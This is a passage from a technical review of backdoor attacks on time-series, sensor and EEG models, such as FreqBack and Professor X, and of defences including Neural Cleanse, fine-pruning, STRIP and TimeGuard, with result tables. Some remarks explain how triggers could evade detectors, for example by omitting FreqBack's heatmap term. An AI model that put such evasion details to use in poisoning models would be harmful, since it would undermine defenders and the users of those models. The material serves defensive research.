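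FreqBack optimises a separate trigger for each sample, but its heatmap term pulls all the triggers towards the same spectrum. The more closely they follow the heatmap, the easier they are to find in an average. An attacker could avoid this by leaving out the heatmap term, which added only 0.6 points to the attack success rate (ASR).

Sorting recordings by label helps when the attacker uses a single target label. In a dataset with four equal classes, a poisoning rate of 5% puts the trigger in a fifth of the target class. The defender then needs 14,400 windows from that class, which requires a dataset of 57,600 windows instead of 230,000. Sorting doesn't help if the target labels are random, because the triggers are then spread over all classes. Classes can also have different clean spectra, so each one needs its own reference.

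Detecting Professor X, the attack by Liu and colleagues, requires a different statistic. The average amplitude may hardly change if the borrowed amplitude is typical, but blending makes the recordings more alike, so the defender should measure how much they vary. In noise-like activity, the standard deviation of the amplitude at each frequency is about 52% of the mean. If an attacker blends 40% of one person's recordings with a trigger of average amplitude, this ratio falls to about 41% at the altered frequencies.

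About 140 of that person's windows would be enough to detect the fall at three standard errors. If the blended recordings make up only 3% of a pooled dataset, the defender needs about 24,000 windows. Checking each contributor separately is therefore much more effective, and it lets the defender compare each frequency with its neighbours in the same person's data. Changes in the strength of real EEG during a session raise the ratio, but usually across neighbouring frequencies. Liu and colleagues did not test their attack against this check.

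### The frequencies a model responds to

A defender who has the model can measure its frequency heatmap, as FreqBack's attacker does. On images, the FREAK detector used a related measure to recognise some triggers, no matter how faint they were. For time-series models, the defender would need a reference heatmap from a clean model with the same architecture, because Huang and colleagues found that heatmaps differ greatly between architectures.

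FreqBack's triggers could be hard to find this way because they concentrate on frequencies to which the model already responds. An attack that isn't tuned to the model's sensitivities is more likely to create an unusual new peak. Fitting a trigger to the model may therefore hide it better in the heatmap, even if it adds little to the attack's success.

Huang and colleagues tested one defence that uses the heatmap. They started with Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method that reconstructs a trigger for each label. If one label requires an unusually small trigger, that label is probably the attacker's target. They ran it on five models for each of three datasets: Epilepsy and RacketSports, with four labels each, and UWave, with eight.

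Ordinary trigger inversion identified FreqBack's target label in 3 of the 15 cases, chose a wrong label in 3 and found nothing in 9. It did about as badly on TSBA, the attack by Jiang and colleagues, with 4 correct labels and 1 wrong one. Trigger inversion therefore seems to work poorly on these time-series models in general, not just against FreqBack.

Huang and colleagues then added a penalty that pulls the reconstructed trigger towards the model's heatmap, much as FreqBack's objective does. Correct identifications rose to 10 of 15, wrong labels fell to 2, and the method found nothing in the other 3. On UWave, it identified the target for all five models, up from one. Guessing among eight labels would rarely get all five right, so this is good evidence that frequency guidance helps.

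### False alarms and loosened thresholds

The published results cover only backdoored models, so it is unknown how often the guided method would wrongly flag a clean one. This is a serious gap because of the thresholds used. Neural Cleanse normally flags a label if its anomaly index exceeds 2. The index is the distance between the size of that label's reconstructed trigger and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8 because they found time-series triggers hard to reconstruct. They also accepted reconstructed triggers that worked on 90% of inputs.

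Suppose the reconstructed triggers for four labels have sizes of 10, 12, 14 and 16. The smallest is not unusual. The median is 13 and the median absolute deviation is 2, so the smallest trigger's index is $3/(1.4826\times2)\approx1.01$. A threshold of 0.8 would flag it, although a threshold of 2 would not. With eight evenly spaced sizes, the two smallest would both exceed 0.8.

The requirement that a reconstructed trigger work on 90% of inputs must have prevented many false alarms, since the ordinary method found nothing in most cases. A heatmap penalty that makes reconstruction easier might also make false alarms more common. Some labels may be easy to reach even in a clean model, and if the attacker chose one of them, the method could identify the right label without detecting the backdoor.

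It is also unclear why the guidance helps. It may direct the search towards frequencies that matter to the model, in which case it should help against other attacks too. Or it may work because FreqBack forces its triggers to resemble the heatmap, so the defender's penalty already matches the trigger. Running the guided method on TSBA, and on FreqBack without its heatmap term, would distinguish the two explanations.

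### Removing a backdoor after finding it

Once Neural Cleanse has identified a target, it can retrain the model to correctly label inputs that carry the reconstructed trigger. The table shows percentages for the ten cases in which the guided method found the right label. The figures before removal come from the main single-label tests.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
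|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy, CNN | 94.6 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 90.5 |
| RacketSports, BiRNN | 88.5 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| RacketSports, LSTM | 83.6 | 77.1 | 100.0 | 42.2 |
| RacketSports, CNN | 78.7 | 77.1 | 97.8 | 75.6 |
| RacketSports, TCN | 91.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UWave, BiRNN | 86.4 | 79.6 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| UWave, LSTM | 62.5 | 54.6 | 91.6 | 41.0 |
| UWave, CNN | 73.9 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
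| UWave, TCN | 87.5 | 31.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| UWave, DynamicConv | 77.3 | 61.4 | 94.0 | 33.7 |

The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% in five of the ten cases. It dropped to zero only for the TCN on UWave, where clean accuracy fell from 87.5% to 31.8%. The two LSTM models gave the best compromise, with ASR a little over 40% and accuracy losses of 6.5 and 7.9 points.

One likely reason for the failures is that Neural Cleanse reconstructs a single pattern for all inputs, while FreqBack creates a different trigger for each. A model can learn to ignore that pattern and still respond to FreqBack's triggers. FreqBack's optimiser can also compute new triggers for the repaired model. If Huang and colleagues did this, some of the attack's remaining success may come from ordinary adversarial examples, which no backdoor removal would prevent. The missing test on an unpoisoned model would show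 the lowest ASR that removal could be expected to reach.

These results still matter to a customer who only wants to know whether to trust a model, because one who finds a backdoor can reject the model instead of repairing it. For that decision, the missing false-alarm rate matters more than the poor removal results.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues also tried defences that do not use frequencies. In fine-pruning, they removed 30% of the neurons (or individual weights, in the recurrent and self-attention models) and then trained the model for ten more epochs. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models and seven datasets in this test.

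| Attack and target labels | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, random | 68.2 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 63.0 |
| PGD, random | 82.9 | 56.8 | 76.5 | 64.4 |
| FreqBack, random | 95.3 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 69.6 |
| TSBA, single | 95.2 | 53.0 | 76.3 | 66.4 |
| FreqBack, single | 99.2 | 79.9 | 81.0 | 70.2 |

With random target labels, fine-pruning lowered FreqBack's attack success rate (ASR) by 24 points, almost as much as it did for PGD and Static triggers. FreqBack's final ASR was higher than theirs mainly because it had started higher. With a single target label, FreqBack lost 19 points and TSBA lost 42, which is better evidence that FreqBack resists fine-pruning. Fine-pruning also lowered the FreqBack models' clean accuracy by about 11 points, so few defenders would be satisfied with the result.

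Huang and colleagues report that FreqBack also resisted Feature Shift Tuning, the defence that resets the final layer, but they gave the defender only 2% of the clean data for retraining. The UWave training set has 352 recordings, so 2% is about seven, fewer than one for each of the eight gestures. A defender with more clean data might do considerably better.

### Professor X and general-purpose detectors

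Professor X got past four general defences: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and fine-pruning. The Neural Cleanse result is unsurprising, because that defence looks for one label that is much easier to reach than the rest. Professor X plants a trigger for every class, so no label necessarily stands out.

Neural Cleanse searches for one change that works on all inputs, but blending adds a different waveform to each recording. If the recordings' phases vary freely, the added waveforms tend to cancel when averaged, and no single pattern represents them well.

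STRIP works best against a conspicuous fixed pattern that keeps controlling the prediction after mixing. When STRIP adds a second EEG recording to a triggered one, the sinusoids of the two recordings combine at each frequency, and their phases determine whether the amplitude grows or shrinks. The amplitude pattern that Professor X borrows as its trigger may not survive this mixing. Professor X can therefore evade STRIP because its trigger is easy to disrupt, but this would be a weakness against a defence that deliberately disrupts inputs.

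The Professor X attack succeeded against the four defences, but none of them examines signal frequencies, so a suitable detector might still recognise the attack from its spectrum.

### A trigger that mixes channels

A spectral detector can also fail when the trigger is not defined by frequency. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the trigger is a matrix that adds small random portions of other channels to some of the EEG channels. The attacker applies it to 5% of the training recordings and labels them with the target class.

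When tested on people who were not in the training data, a poisoned EEGNet assigned 92.0% to 98.4% of triggered recordings to the target class on three tasks. An unpoisoned EEGNet did so for only 4.6% to 20.7%, so the poisoned training created a backdoor. Accuracy on clean data changed by less than three percentage points. The attack was less reliable with the smaller training sets from individual people, where the attack success rate on one task was 45.9%.

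The paper's average spectrograms, which plot power against time and frequency, look almost the same before and after filtering. They come from a separate attack on untampered models, in which the attacker optimises the matrix to keep the distortion small. The backdoor uses a random matrix without this optimisation, so the spectrograms are not direct evidence that the backdoor is hard to see.

The backdoor's matrix may change the recordings considerably. Its random entries have a stated variance of 0.05, so with 22 channels of equal power, they add on average $22\times0.05=1.1$ times the original power to each altered channel, roughly doubling it. If 0.05 was actually the standard deviation, the increase is only 5.5%. Either way, when the channels have similarly shaped spectra, mixing them changes the overall level without adding a new peak. A defender who compares only the shapes of the spectra,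 or rescales each channel first, would probably miss the change.

Comparing channels is more promising. If two channels are independent and have equal power, adding 0.2 times the second to the first raises the first channel's power by only $0.2^2=4\%$, and a test of one frequency needs about 5,600 windows to detect this. The cross-spectrum, which is the average product of the two channels' DFT coefficients with one of them conjugated, changes from zero to 0.2 times the clean power, and detecting that takes about 110 windows. Real EEG channels already share activity, so a defender would have to look for a change in an existing relationship. Still, a detector for multichannel data should examine cross-spectra as well as the spectrum of each channel.

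### A training defence for forecasting models

*TimeGuard* instead tries to keep poisoned data out of training. The paper adapts 13 existing defences to forecasting and proposes its own, also called TimeGuard. None of the 13 is a Fourier or DCT detector. The tests include FreqBack-TSF, which adapts FreqBack to forecasting and uses one optimised trigger for all inputs.

The standard attack poisons 3% of the time points and 30% of the channels. The model takes 12 readings as input and forecasts the next 12. Spectral analysis is difficult here because a window of 12 readings has only six frequencies above zero. Most channels are also clean, so averaging over all of them weakens the evidence. In the white-noise example, if only one channel in ten carries the trigger, averaging all ten raises the number of windows needed from 576 to 5,760, even when the noise is independent across channels.

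TimeGuard therefore decides separately for each channel which windows to trust. It begins with two tests and keeps only windows that pass both:

- It trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker has built a link from trigger to forecast, but not necessarily one in the other direction, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct.
- It measures how closely each window correlates with its nearest neighbours, giving most weight to readings around the boundary between past and future. Poisoned windows with similar triggers and targets should be unusually alike.

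Each test selects 20% of the windows. TimeGuard trains for ten epochs on the windows that pass both tests, then gradually adds others that have a low forecasting error and are not too similar to the windows still excluded. It stops adding windows when it reaches half of the data.

A theorem in the paper is meant to justify the similarity test. It treats the forecaster as a weighted average of training examples, in which examples closer to the input count more. In this simplified model, the distance between the triggered forecast $\hat y(x)$ and the attacker's target $T(x)$ satisfies

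$$\lVert\hat y(x)-T(x)\rVert\le\frac{N_{bg}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_p\,e^{-\gamma\sigma_p^2}}+L_T\,\sigma_p.$$

Here $N_p$ and $N_{bg}$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $\sigma_p$ measures how far the poisoned inputs are from the triggered input. $M$ bounds how far clean targets can be from the attacker's target, $\varepsilon$ is the largest similarity between the triggered input and a clean one, $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $L_T$ bounds how quickly the target can change with the input. If $\gamma\sigma_p^2$ rises from 0 to 3, the first term grows about twentyfold.

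The theorem shows that tightly clustered triggers are sufficient for success when the other quantities are favourable, but not that they are necessary, because the actual distance can be small even when its upper limit is large. A measurement on weather data provides better evidence. In the attacked channels, poisoned windows were much closer to their neighbours than clean windows were to theirs.

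The table gives results for FreqBack-TSF on the traffic dataset PEMS03, averaged over three forecasting models. A good defence keeps the clean error low and the distance from the attacker's target high. The paper combines the two into a score where 0.5 means no benefit.

| Defence | Error on clean inputs | Distance from attacker's target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.58 | 14.68 | – |
| Spectral Signatures | 18.77 | 14.03 | 0.475 |
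| Fine-tuning | 18.84 | 22.48 | 0.641 |
| Fine-pruning | 19.07 | 23.54 | 0.647 |
| PDB, the best existing defence | 19.51 | 26.01 | 0.652 |
| TimeGuard | 17.63 | 57.76 | 0.847 |

With TimeGuard, forecasts were almost four times as far from the attacker's target as with no defence, with hardly any loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Unlike fine-tuning, fine-pruning and PDB, TimeGuard needs no data known to be clean. It took about 58% longer than ordinary training. However, a forecast far from the attacker's target is not necessarily accurate, since a wildly wrong forecast would also be far away.

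Without a defence, FreqBack-TSF came within 14.7 of its target, compared with 17.8 for a fixed random trigger and 14.2 for BackTime, which uses a trained generator. Optimising the trigger therefore seems to help in forecasting as well. The comparison does not show whether the frequency guidance contributed, because the random trigger was not optimised.

TimeGuard's advantage varied by dataset. On the electricity-transformer dataset ETTm1, it scored 0.652 against the BackTime attack, barely ahead of PDB's 0.648. Its clean error also rose by about 14%, so the "within 5%" in the paper's abstract does not hold on every dataset.

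The paper also used the random trigger and BackTime to test three detectors that check inputs while the model is in use. The best, TeCo, had an average AUROC of 0.551. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. STRIP's AUROC, averaged over the three forecasting models, was at most 0.518 on any dataset. STRIP took up to 278 seconds for 200 samples, compared with about 2.5 seconds for forecasting alone.

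TimeGuard compares past and future values, so it cannot be applied unchanged to classifiers. The similarity test could be applied to them, and it resembles the search for unusually uniform amplitudes in Professor X's poisoned data. The original FreqBack would probably be harder to detect this way than FreqBack-TSF, because it uses a separate trigger for each sample, so the poisoned recordings have less in common.

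### What carries over from images

The statistics above apply to both pixels and sensor readings. But Zeng and colleagues' trained detector also relied on the spectrum that nearly all photographs share, and sensor data have no common spectrum. Huang and colleagues' eight datasets alone include stock prices, household appliances, hand gestures and EEG, and a spectrum that is normal in one could be highly suspicious in another.

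Even recordings of the same kind can differ in format. The three EEG datasets in the channel-mixing experiments all have 128 samples per second after preprocessing, but their windows last 1, 1.3 and 2 seconds. A 10-hertz brain rhythm therefore appears at DFT index 10 in one dataset, 13 in another and 20 in the third. A detector that learned what is normal at each index from one dataset would apply the wrong baselines to the other two. To avoid this, it would have to use frequencies in hertz. Even then, differences in sampling rate and filtering would change which frequencies are present.

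These datasets also differ in their number of channels (32, 56 and 22), while a colour photograph always has three, each with a fixed meaning. Liu and colleagues list differences in electrode layout and sampling rate as an obstacle for attackers who want one method for many EEG tasks. These differences also make it hard to build one detector for all of those tasks.

Triggers are also hard to detect in machine data, because normal machine spectra contain narrow peaks like those a sinusoidal trigger produces. A motor turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute vibrates at 25 hertz and often at multiples of it. If it slows to 1,470, the tenth multiple moves from 250 to 245 hertz, a shift of five DFT indices in one-second windows. A detector that flags any new peak would raise an alarm each time the speed changed, while a trigger at 247 hertz might be mistaken for the machine's own vibration.

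A defender who also measures the motor's speed can resample the vibration to a fixed number of readings per revolution. The machine's own peaks then stay at the same places in the spectrum at every speed, but a trigger at a fixed frequency in hertz moves when the speed changes. An attacker who knows the speed can vary the trigger's frequency to match, but that requires more access than adding a fixed tone.

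Sensor data have one advantage over photographs, because a fixed sensor often records the same person or machine for months. A defender can therefore compare a new recording with earlier ones from the same source instead of with an average over many sources, which reduces the natural variation that would otherwise hide a trigger. This works only if the earlier recordings are clean, and the defender needs to update the reference when someone moves an electrode or replaces a bearing.
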